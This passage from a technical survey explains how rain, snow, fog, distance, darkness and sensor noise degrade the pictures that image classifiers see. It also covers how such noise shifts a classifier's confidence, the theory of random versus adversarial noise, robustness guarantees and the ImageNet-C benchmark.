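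Drops on the lens or windscreen act as small extra lenses. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) describes how they distort and blur the view behind them, and mentions a dark band around their edges. *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (Hao, You and colleagues, 2026) simulates drops by modelling the water's movement, the shape of each drop and the path of light through it. Simulators that draw only falling rain can miss the main effect. In the 6,028 real rainy driving photographs that Tremblay and colleagues selected, there were out-of-focus drops on the lens but no visible falling rain.

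The program by Tijink and colleagues does not model such drops either. They compared the overall statistics of simulated and real pictures. Their program's pictures came closest to one collection of real rain, but a generative method's came closer to another collection, which was taken from inside cars and often showed drops on the glass.

These effects also last for different lengths of time. Streaks appear in new places in each frame, so averaging frames reduces them. A drop on the lens can stay until a wiper removes it, and a road can stay wet for hours.

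### Snow and generative weather

Snowflakes fall at roughly 1 metre per second, so during a 5-millisecond exposure a flake moves only about its own width. It appears as a pale blob and hides more of the background than a raindrop does. Distant flakes form a veil, as distant rain does. Lying snow covers road markings and outlines. When fresh, it also reflects 80% or more of the light, while cameras typically expose for a mid-grey scene that reflects about 18%. If snow fills the frame, automatic exposure may cut the light to a quarter, and a deer then appears as a dark, noisy shape.

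Some generative video models offer separate controls for these effects. *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models* (2025) defines the strength of falling snow as the number of flakes per unit of volume per second, and that of snow on the ground as its height. The model learned from simulated, generated and real videos. In *MeteoVerse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 50,000 real clips of rain, snow and fog. Another AI model rated the weather's intensity in each clip from 0 to 1 by how severe it looked, so an intensity of 0.5 has no known equivalent in metres of visibility or millimetres of rain per hour.

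Generative models can also change the object that a test is supposed to keep fixed. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear photographs, using two rule-based programs and four generative models. Three AI models judged whether each picture looked realistic and still showed the same scene. They accepted 95% of the pictures from the best generative model and 26% from the better rule-based program. That program's acceptance rate was 62% for fog, because adding simple fog mostly means lowering the contrast.

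For the better conventional program, 97.5% of rejections were solely for an unrealistic appearance, whereas for two of the best generative models, 74% and 67% were solely for changes to the scene's content. These models had altered S as well as g in the image-formation equation. If a model adds snow but also reshapes the deer's head, we can't tell whether the snow caused a classifier's error. Ruck and colleagues did not check the AI judgements against people's, and they recommend using the scores only to rank methods.

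### Pixels on target

Distance reduces the number of pixels that an object covers, even in perfectly clear air. Lines from the top and bottom of an object of height H cross at the lens and continue to the sensor, which forms two similar triangles. If the object is Z metres away and the lens has focal length F, the height of its image is F · H/Z. Dividing by the width of a pixel gives

pixels on target = f · H / Z

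where f is the focal length measured in pixels. A 4-millimetre lens on a sensor with pixels 4 micrometres wide has an f of 1,000. With that camera, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall spans 85 pixels at 20 metres and 17 pixels at 100 metres. If the pedestrian is 0.5 metres wide, the area falls from about 2,100 pixels to 85.

Shrinking an image can have the same effect as distance. Many classifiers accept images 224 pixels wide, and shrinking a 2,000-pixel-wide photograph to that width divides f by about nine. The pedestrian at 20 metres then spans fewer than 10 pixels. Cropping the photograph to the pedestrian before shrinking it avoids this loss, but another program has to find the pedestrian first.

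In clear air, a surface stays equally bright in the picture as it gets farther away. Each square centimetre of a pedestrian's coat sends less light to the camera, but each pixel covers more square centimetres, and the two effects cancel. The total light received from the pedestrian falls because it reaches fewer pixels.

**Lens blur** spreads each point of light over a small spot. The spot's width in pixels stays about the same for all objects in focus, so blur matters more for objects that appear small in the image. A spot 2 pixels wide is 2% of the pedestrian's height at 20 metres and 12% at 100 metres.

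**Atmospheric turbulence** comes from pockets of warm and cool air that bend light by slightly different amounts, making distant objects shimmer above a hot road. A common simulation shifts each part of the picture by a small random amount, with neighbouring parts moving together, then blurs it and adds sensor noise. The blur angle is roughly λ/r, where λ is the wavelength of light and r is the width over which the air leaves the light nearly undistorted. If r is 1 centimetre, the blur for green light is about 55 millionths of a radian. This is 0.06 pixels for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and 5.5 pixels for a long telephoto lens with a focal length of 100,000 pixels. Turbulence is therefore a problem for long-range surveillance but hardly matters for an ordinary car camera. The distortion changes many times a second, so it differs from frame to frame, unlike fog.

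**Compression** also affects small objects more. The pedestrian at 100 metres can fit into three of JPEG's 8-by-8-pixel blocks, and rounding in each block spreads errors from the background into the figure. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) cites work that treated video compression as additional blur. This simplifies calculation, but blur does not reproduce the false edges between blocks.

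### Johnson's criteria

The number of pixels needed depends on the task. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, proposed a rule based on tests with human observers. He measured detail in cycles, where one cycle is a dark stripe and a light stripe side by side. The rule gives the number of cycles an observer must resolve across a target to succeed at the task half the time. Later versions specify that the cycles are counted across the target's smaller dimension. A cycle takes at least two pixels, and the last two columns use this minimum for a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and a camera with an f of 1,000.

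| Task | Cycles | Minimum pixels across | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | 1.0 | 2 | 250 m |
| Recognise its class, such as a tank or a jeep | 4.0 | 8 | 63 m |
| Identify which member of the class it is | 6.4 | 13 | 39 m |

A later formula extends the rule to other probabilities. If N is the number of cycles resolved and N50 is the number in the table, the probability of success is

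P = (N/N50)^E / [1 + (N/N50)^E], with E = 2.7 + 0.7 · (N/N50)

The probability of recognition, P, is about 19% at 100 metres, where the pedestrian provides 2.5 cycles, and 69% at 50 metres. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) uses the same formula to estimate how likely a human operator is to spot an intruder on camera.

The rule is easy to apply too widely. Sjaardema and colleagues write that many engineers remember that detection takes four pixels but forget the conditions under which that number applies. In one later study, the number of cycles needed for detection rose from 0.5 against a plain background to 2.5 against a cluttered one. Viewing angle also matters, since a ship is far easier to recognise from the side than from the front. ACQUIRE, a US Army model from 1990, adjusted the numbers to 0.75 cycles for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification,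 and accounted for both the height and width of the target.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, found a deeper fault. Johnson's rule considers only the finest stripes that an observer can see, so two cameras with the same limit get the same score even if one shows coarser detail much more clearly. Nor can the rule predict any benefit from sharpening the edges in a picture. Their replacement adds up the visible contrast over all stripe widths:

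TTP = ∫ √[C / T(ξ)] dξ

Here C is the contrast between the target and its background, and T(ξ) is the lowest contrast at which an observer using the camera can see stripes of frequency ξ. The sum covers the frequencies where C is greater than T. Blur raises T mostly for fine stripes, while noise can raise it for coarse ones too. Engineers multiply the result by the target's apparent size to get a score, which they compare with the score needed for each task.

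Surveillance engineers often use a simpler measure, the number of pixels per metre at the target, which equals f/Z. According to Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4*, the 2014 edition of the international standard took its minimum sizes from analogue television and did not allow for noise or compression. The 2025 edition introduced new pixel densities.

All the models from Johnson to TTP predict how well people perform. A neural network may rely on different details, so its accuracy at each size has to be measured in experiments, which a later section describes.

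### Blur, subsampling and noise

Simulators of low resolution usually start with a sharp picture x and calculate

y = (x ∗ k)↓s + n

The symbol ∗ k means that each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, which imitates the lens and the area of a larger pixel. The arrow means keeping only every s-th pixel in each direction. The noise n comes last because each pixel of the low-resolution camera adds its own. If software added the noise before shrinking the picture, the averaging would remove much of it. To imitate a pedestrian at 100 metres using a photograph taken at 20 metres, s should be 5. The blur should also match the simulated camera. Becker and colleagues found that two toolkits offer "Gaussian blur" with five levels of severity, but the same level produces a different amount of blur in each, so a level alone does not correspond to a distance.

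Leaving out the blur causes **aliasing**, in which fine detail turns into a false coarse pattern. Suppose a row of pixels across a striped animal has the values

10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0

Keeping every second pixel gives 10, 10, 10, 10, a plain white animal. If the animal moves by one pixel, the result is 0, 0, 0, 0, a plain black one. Averaging each pair first gives 5, 5, 5, 5 in both positions, which also loses the stripes but keeps the overall brightness right. A camera likewise cannot correctly record stripes narrower than one pixel. Stripes that repeat every 1.5 pixels, for example, appear to repeat every 3. Lens blur removes only some of this aliasing, so a tiny movement of the camera can change the pixels of a distant object considerably.

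Upscaling adds pixels but cannot recover the lost detail. With s = 5, one number replaces 25, and many different sets of 25 numbers have the same average. In the short row above, the pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all become 5. An upscaling network fills in detail based on its training pictures. A sharp fox and a sharp dog may both shrink to exactly the same grey smudge, and the network may produce either one. Upscaling can still help a classifier that was trained on larger objects, much as raising the gain helped the detector in Pais and colleagues' dark photographs.

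Several frames can provide detail that a single frame lacks. If camera movement shifts the image by a fraction of a pixel between frames, each frame samples the scene at different points, and software can combine them into a sharper picture. This works only if the animal being photographed holds still or the software can work out how it moved.

### How distance, fog and darkness compound

Fog reduces the contrast of each pixel, distance reduces the number of pixels, and darkness makes each pixel noisier relative to its signal. A short calculation shows how the effects multiply. Suppose a target differs from its background by D electrons per pixel in clear air, covers n pixels, and has independent noise of standard deviation σ in each. In fog, the differences add up to n · D · t, while the noise in the sum is σ√n. The signal-to-noise ratio for the whole target is therefore

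D · t · √n / σ

The area n is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so √n is inversely proportional to the distance. The table applies this to the pedestrian in fog with a visibility of 200 metres, with D and σ fixed.

| Distance | Height in pixels | Contrast left | Ratio, relative to 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 85 | 74% | 100% |
| 50 m | 34 | 47% | 26% |
| 100 m | 17 | 22% | 6% |
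| 200 m | 8.5 | 5% | 0.7% |

Moving from 20 to 100 metres divides the ratio by about 17, a factor of 5 from the smaller size multiplied by 3.3 from the fog. If the light then falls to a sixteenth of its original level, shot noise alone cuts the ratio by another factor of 4, for a total of about 66. Read noise would lower the ratio further.

The calculation covers only whether a uniform patch stands out from its background. Telling a dog from a fox depends on smaller features, such as the ears and muzzle, which cover fewer pixels and disappear sooner. Blur removes them, and noise then hides what is left. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1981 study in which photo interpreters rated 250 military scenes. Adding blur to a noisy picture lowered their ratings much more than adding noise to a blurred one.

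## How noise in the image becomes variation in the belief

Fog, blur and sensor noise change thousands of pixel values at once. A classifier choosing between two labels reduces these changes to one number, the margin. We can therefore calculate their effect in two steps, first on the margin and then on the probabilities.

### From the pixels to the margin

Let M(x) be the deer logit minus the dog logit for a picture x with d pixel values. A small change n in the picture gives approximately

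M(x + n) ≈ M(x) + g_1·n_1 + … + g_d·n_d

where g_i is the change in the margin per unit change in value i. The list g of all these slopes is called the gradient. (In this section g stands for the gradient, not for the nuisance variables.)

Suppose the noise n averages zero. Its covariance matrix Σ has one entry for each pair of pixel values. Σ_ij measures how strongly the noise in values i and j varies together, and Σ_ii is the variance of value i. The mean margin m is then M(x), and the variance of the margin is

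s² = gᵀΣg

which is shorthand for adding up g_i · g_j · Σ_ij over all pairs. The rule holds for any linear calculation, and *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) applies it to methods that explain a network's answers. If the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, only the terms with i = j remain, and s = σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. Under the Poisson-Gaussian model Σ_ii grows with brightness, so a given slope adds more variance in a bright part of the picture than in a dark one.

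If the margin follows a Gaussian distribution, the chance that it falls below zero is

P(label changes) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Shot noise and rounding errors aren't Gaussian in a single pixel, but the margin adds up contributions from many pixels. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, show that for independent noise the sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of pixels grows, as long as a few pixels don't dominate it.

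### From the margin to the belief

Take two classes and a mean margin of 2. The noise-free belief in the leading class is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88.

| Margin's standard deviation s | Chance of a changed label | Mean belief | Belief at one s below and above the mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.87 | 0.82 and 0.92 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.73 and 0.95 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.78 | 0.50 and 0.98 |

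The noise leaves the mean margin at 2 in every row, but the mean belief falls because the softmax curve flattens near 1. When s is 2, a margin one standard deviation below the mean cuts the belief from 0.88 to 0.50, while a margin equally far above it raises the belief only to 0.98. The beliefs therefore bunch near 1 and trail off towards 0. Their median stays at 0.88 because half the margins are still above 2.

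Applying the linear rule to the belief itself would miss this skew. The slope of the belief at 0.88 is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105 per unit of margin, so the rule would give 0.88 ± 0.21 when s is 2. The upper end, 1.09, is impossible for a probability. A better approximation for the mean belief is 1/(1 + exp(−m/√(1 + πs²/8))), which gives 0.78.

With more than two classes, each rival has its own margin and its own s. In the clear frame of the deer from the first section, the margin is 0.79 over dog and 1.82 over fox. If s is 1 for both, deer has a 21% chance of falling behind dog and a 3% chance of falling behind fox. Both can happen at once, so the chance of deer losing the lead is between 21% and 25%. To get an exact figure, Han and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution with one dimension per rival, which accounts for how the margins vary together.

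The reported probability does not indicate how large s is. Two pictures can both get a belief of 0.88, but if s is 0.5 for one and 2 for the other, the second is about 5,000 times as likely to change its label. Han and colleagues trained a small network to separate pictures whose labels were stable under noise from pictures whose labels were not, and it was right for 92% of new pictures. An identical network trained to separate pictures with high reported probabilities from those with low ones was right for only 58%, so stability is associated with visible features that the reported probability largely doesn't reflect. The stable pictures tended to show brightly coloured objects against contrasting backgrounds, while the unstable ones often showed dull-coloured objects that were close in colour to their backgrounds.

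The rule is also fast. For 50 small photographs, Han and colleagues needed 1 hour and 41 minutes on an ordinary processor to classify 10,000 noisy copies of each and count how many labels changed. The linear rule took 8 seconds. A variant that averages the margin and its gradient over five noisy copies took 41 seconds and was more accurate.

### Where the rule fails

The slopes in g describe the network only near the original picture. As the noise grows, the margin stops changing in a straight line, and the estimates by Han and colleagues became less accurate. This curvature can also make the mean margin m in the formula differ from the margin of the noise-free picture. Many networks are built from units that output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Like clipping in dark pixels, this raises the average of zero-mean noise, and later layers may add up thousands of these shifts.

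The approximation loses accuracy faster in some networks than in others. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) reports that it works particularly well for units that pass on a small fraction of negative inputs instead of replacing them with 0. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an alternative that calculates the output's mean and covariance from those of the input.

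The shortcut s = σ‖g‖ fails when noise is correlated between pixels, though the full formula still holds. Suppose the margin depends on 100 pixels, each with a slope of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1. If the noise is independent, s² = 100 × 0.01 = 1, and a margin of 2 gives a 2.3% chance of a changed label. If the noise in every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.2, the 9,900 off-diagonal terms add 19.8 to s², which raises s to 4.6 and the chance to 33%. But if half the slopes are +0.1 and half are −0.1, the shared noise partly cancels, s falls to 0.9, and the chance is only 1.3%. The effect of correlated noise therefore depends on both its strength and whether its pattern matches the pattern of slopes.

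In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on photographs with independent Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of a test set correctly at the strongest noise setting, but only 10% on the published version of the same test, whose noisy pictures had been JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Compression does more than correlate the noise, so the experiment doesn't isolate correlation as the cause, but it shows that accuracy on independent noise may be a poor guide to accuracy on processed photographs.

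Fog, glare and darkness cause a different failure because they shift the mean margin. Tsuei and colleagues note that sensor noise is the special case in which the scene does not change. Suppose that fog lowers the mean deer margin from 2 to −2 while sensor noise keeps s at 0.5. The classifier then wrongly answers "dog" with a typical belief of 0.88, and the chance that it answers "deer" on the next frame is only 0.003%.

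Over many days, changes in conditions add to the variance, so the total is the average variance within each condition plus the variance of the means between conditions. If such fog covers the field on one morning in five, the variance within conditions is 0.25 and the variance between them is 2.56. The overall mean is 1.2 and s is 1.7, for which the rule gives a 24% chance of "dog". The true figure is 20%, so the rule is fairly accurate on average. But it is inaccurate for any single morning, because on each one the classifier is either almost always right or almost always wrong.

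### Random noise and worst-case noise

An attacker can choose the change that lowers the margin fastest, which is a step straight against the gradient. If the boundary between two labels is flat, the shortest step that reaches it has length

r = m / ‖g‖

where the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. A random change of length L is spread over d perpendicular directions, and only one of them is the gradient's. Its squared length in that direction is typically L²/d, so it moves towards or away from the boundary by only about L/√d. It must therefore be about √d times as long as the attacker's change to reach the boundary.

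*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that this √d ratio also holds, up to constant factors, for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is about 390. This ratio explains how a network can withstand visible grain and still fail on an invisible change. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of random noise, including Gaussian noise.

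Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who may combine only k randomly chosen patterns. The change must then be about √(d/k) times as long as in the worst case. If k is 1% of d, that is only 10 times as long, which may still be invisible. In tests on four image networks with 1,000 pictures each, the average length was within 10% of the prediction, even when k was 1% of d. They also built a change entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "Pineapple".

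Weather differs from both random noise and adversarial perturbations. Uniform fog has only a few adjustable quantities, such as density and brightness, so it isn't a random direction in 150,000 dimensions, and nobody adjusts those quantities to fool the classifier. How far fog moves the margin depends on how its pattern lines up with the gradient, not on the number of pixels.

Ford and colleagues used the same geometry to argue that random and worst-case errors are closely linked. With independent noise s = σ‖g‖, so m/s equals r/σ and the error rate is μ = Φ(−r/σ). Solving for r gives

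r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of a picture when σ is 0.1. Then r is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. For a colour picture 32 pixels wide and high, which has 3,072 values, the noise itself typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. An error rate of just 1% under random noise thus implies that an error exists more than 20 times closer to the original picture.

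Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors they could find by attacking several networks. Most results were close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies got the label "miniature poodle" at a σ of 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network labeled "indri".

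They also prove a result that does not assume a flat boundary. If a fraction μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Of all boundary shapes, a flat one keeps the errors farthest away. The distance in this theorem is from the noisy copies, though, not from the clean picture.

The two papers agree on the mathematics. Fawzi and colleagues start from the distance to the boundary and find that random noise must be very large to cross it. Ford and colleagues infer from the errors caused by large noise that the boundary must be close. If so, training against either noise or attacks should also reduce errors from the other, and it did in most of their tests. The benefit did not extend to every kind of degradation. Training on Gaussian noise raised one network's accuracy on noisy photographs from 40.3% to 67.5%, but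 lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in simulated fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast. A network trained against attacks, on a set of smaller photographs, was 55.3% accurate at the lowest contrast, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Both kinds of training may make a network less sensitive to faint differences, which are all that remain visible in thick fog.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial task with practically unlimited training data. They found that ordinary errors occurred mostly near the true boundary between classes, where people would also struggle, while attacks succeeded almost everywhere, often on obvious cases. Restricting the attacker to pictures that might occur in the task removed 90% of the errors caused by attacks. Many worst-case errors may therefore be irrelevant to a camera in the rain, because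 it never produces the pictures that cause them.

### Denoising, super-resolution and the data processing inequality

If noise makes a belief vary, cleaning the picture first seems an obvious remedy. The data processing inequality limits what this can achieve. Let y be the correct label, x the picture and z a processed version that a program calculates from x alone. Then

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about the other. A version for classifiers states that the best possible classifier for z makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for x. The proof takes one sentence: processing the picture and then classifying it is itself one way of classifying x, so the best way of classifying x can't be worse. Soatto applies this to vision in general and concludes that an ideal classifier gains nothing from pre-processing.

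The inequality covers noise removal, sharpening, defogging and super-resolution (upscaling by a trained network), so none of them can restore information that the picture has lost. They might make the belief steadier without making it more accurate. In the extreme case, a program that replaces every picture with plain grey removes all the information, and therefore all variation in the belief.

Real classifiers, however, aren't ideal. Removing noise can help a classifier trained only on clean photographs because it makes new pictures look more like the training pictures. Higher gain can help with dark pictures for the same reason.

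Processing can help even when the training pictures are just as noisy as the test pictures. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analysed a simple problem with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points around its own mean. A nearly ideal classifier estimates the two means from training examples and assigns each new example to the class with the nearer mean. Each estimate contains some error in every dimension, including those that carry no information about the class. Their processing step discards many of these uninformative dimensions and keeps all of the difference between the classes. With 2,000 numbers per example, 1,000 training examples per class and means three standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of 10.6%. Reducing each example to 1,000 numbers lowers it to 8.8%. With unlimited training data, the rate would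 be 6.7% with or without the processing.

Turgeman and Tirer then added noise to a standard set of small photographs and trained classifiers with and without a noise-removal network in front. They had trained that network on 15,000 other, clean photographs. Noise removal lowered the error rate, and the benefit shrank once the classifier had plenty of labelled pictures, as the theory predicts. The gain doesn't contradict the inequality, because the noise-removal network adds knowledge from its own training, not information about the object in the new picture.

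Older experiments found that the type of processing matters, and that a picture that looks clean to people isn't necessarily easier for a network to classify. In *ISP4ML* (2019), traditional noise removal barely affected classification accuracy. *Dirty Pixels* (2017) shows dark, blurred pictures that a standard network still mislabels after conventional noise removal. A system that learned noise removal, sharpening and classification together labelled them correctly, although its processed pictures contained more noise and scored poorly on the usual measures of image quality.

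New data can add information that processing existing data can't. Soatto points out that a camera can recover lost detail by moving closer, reveal what is behind an obstacle by moving around it, and reduce noise by averaging over time.

### Guarantees and the noise they assume

Engineers who need more than an estimate can choose between several kinds of guarantee, each covering a specified set of changes to a picture. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) argues that a guarantee against every possible change is often too strict for random noise, and instead seeks an upper limit on the chance of an error.

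Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee by adding noise on purpose. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let p be the share of copies that get this label. If p is more than one half, the winning label stays the same for every change to the original picture that is shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

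*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this result to Cohen and colleagues (2019). The formula is again the distance to a flat boundary, with 1 − p as the error rate. A flat boundary is the worst case here, so the guarantee holds for any network. It applies only to the vote, not to a single run.

The guaranteed distance is small compared with the added noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then R is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, R amounts to a change of 0.0015 per value. This is less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and far less than the change in brightness when a cloud passes.

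The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. The program can only estimate p by sampling, so it uses a cautious lower limit in the formula. *RRISE* (2026) notes that the original experiments used up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which for 50,000 pictures takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *RRISE* reduces this computation by training a second network to predict the vote. *Position* (2025) explains that the guarantee applies to additive changes, which add a number to each pixel value. Fog and shadow can be written in this form, but the numbers are usually far too large for the guarantee to cover. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) is part of a line of work that adapts smoothing to more structured changes.

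Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a classifier still gives the correct label after a random change from a stated distribution. It allows for rare errors, and sampling is enough to estimate it. If 3,000 random changes cause no error, the true error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured it for microscope pictures of bowel tissue in nine classes. One standard network, ResNet-18, had an accuracy of 90.68% on clean pictures. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% for poor focus, 40.20% for motion blur, 62.84% for one direction of brightness change and 76.83% for the other. A larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on clean pictures, but its probabilistic robustness for motion blur was only slightly higher, at 40.74%.

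These scores include pictures that the network got wrong before any change, so errors on clean pictures account for up to 9 points of each shortfall. Like any label-change probability, the scores also depend on the chosen distribution of changes, and the test doesn't measure how often blur occurs in practice.

Formal verification tries to prove that a network labels every picture in a stated set correctly, rather than testing a sample of them. A program called a verifier treats the network as a system of equations and searches the set for a picture that gets a wrong label. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied a verifier named Marabou to a prototype network from the aircraft maker Airbus. The network sorts greyscale pictures of 32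 by 32 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly, and the researchers examined only those.

They tested three kinds of change. Noise let each pixel change separately by up to a limit ε, brightness added the same number b to every pixel, and contrast multiplied each pixel's distance from a fixed grey by the same factor. To encode brightness changes for the verifier, they put an extra layer in front of the network, with a single new input that adds b to every pixel. They also saved time by reusing results, since a proof for a large limit covers all smaller limits and a counterexample for a small limit also counts for larger ones. This settled 59% of the noise and brightness queries without running the verifier. The noise and brightness results cover the 1,097 pictures whose analysis finished in time.

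| Change allowed | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to ±0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Contrast, factor from 0.5 to 1.5 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Noise, up to ±0.05 per pixel | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| Noise, up to ±0.1 per pixel | 1% | 76% | 23% |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce camera noise but can't predict outdoor light. However, the comparison is uneven, because a brightness change has one adjustable number, while the noise query lets the verifier choose the worst value for each of 1,024 pixels. By the linear rule, worst-case noise moves the margin by ε times the sum of the slopes' sizes, while in a brightness change the positive and negative slopes partly cancel. If all slopes had the same size and random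 signs, worst-case noise would typically move the margin √1,024 = 32 times as far as a brightness change with the same limit. Worst-case noise of 0.05 would then match a brightness change of 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Random sensor noise wouldn't line up with the slopes' signs in this way, so the results don't show that the network would fail in ordinary camera noise.

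The brightness proofs also have a gap, because the study's formula doesn't clip pixel values that exceed 1. Adding 0.5 to a pixel value of 0.7 gives 1.2, which a real camera would clip to 1.

The contrast query nearly describes fog. For an object at a single distance, fog changes the contrast by a factor equal to the transmission t, around a fixed grey equal to the airlight A. But Elboher and colleagues set that grey to 0.26, their average pixel brightness, which is much darker than the daytime fog that Mohamed and Huang measured. Covering real fog would require changing contrast and brightness together, which Elboher and colleagues leave for later work.

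## Experiments with simulated corruption, and how well they predict real conditions

Researchers cannot photograph the same scene in fog and in clear air at the same moment, but they can simulate the fog with software. They take a photograph whose label they know, apply a corruption such as blur or artificial fog, and run the classifier on both versions. Any difference between the two predictions comes from the corruption. The method requires no field trips and yields millions of test pictures, but its results apply outdoors only to the extent that the corruptions resemble the effects of real weather and cameras.

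### ImageNet-C and its error score

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for most later tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 75 altered versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images.

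| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values) |
| Blur | Poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of these simulations are much cruder than the physical models described earlier. The fog is a random cloud pattern that ignores distance, so a deer and the hill a kilometre behind it fade equally. The frost is a semi-transparent photograph of ice crystals laid over the picture.

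Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For corruption c the score, called the corruption error, is

CE_c = (E_1 + … + E_5) / (A_1 + … + A_5)

where E_s is the network's share of wrong answers at severity s and A_s is AlexNet's. The average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and lower is better.

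A network can improve its mCE just by making fewer errors on all pictures, including clean ones. For example, if AlexNet is wrong on 44% of clean pictures and 80% of corrupted ones, and a newer network is wrong on 24% and 61%, the newer network's corruption error is 61/80, or 76%, which is better than AlexNet's. However, corruption adds 37 percentage points to the newer network's error rate and only 36 to AlexNet's. The relative mCE divides these increases, which gives 37/36, or 103%.

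The numbers in the example are close to the first real results. ResNet-50, then a standard network, made errors on 23.9% of clean pictures against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its mCE was 76.7. Its relative mCE was 105.0, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better network designs had barely changed how much accuracy networks lost to corruption. The exceptions included DenseNet-121, which made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6%) but had a lower mCE (73.4), and the large network ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2.

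The mean corruption error (mCE) gives frost and JPEG compression equal weight, although most phone photos are compressed and few are taken through frost. Ideally, the weights would match how often each corruption occurs in use, but nobody knows those frequencies in an open environment.

ImageNet-C contains a single random draw of each corruption for each photograph and severity, so it measures accuracy over many scenes but not how much a classifier's predictions for one scene vary. To measure stability, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion test, ImageNet-P, from short sequences of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame differs slightly from the one before, for example because the picture has moved by one pixel. When the picture's scale changed slightly from frame to frame, ResNet-18, a small network, changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

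A good ImageNet-C score does not guarantee a low label-change probability. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the numbers inside a network, made one network more accurate on corrupted pictures but less stable on the sequences.

### Where current models stand

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a network from Meta with 7 billion weights that learned from pictures without labels or captions. The researchers tested it by freezing the network and training only a simple classifier on its output, using clean ImageNet pictures. It scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The comparable score for ResNet-50 is 76.7 if the 19.6 is an mCE, or 60.8 if it is a plain error rate, so DINOv3's score is at least two thirds lower either way. DINOv3 misclassifies 11.6% of clean pictures, so corruption raises its error rate by at most about 8 percentage points, compared with 37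 for ResNet-50.

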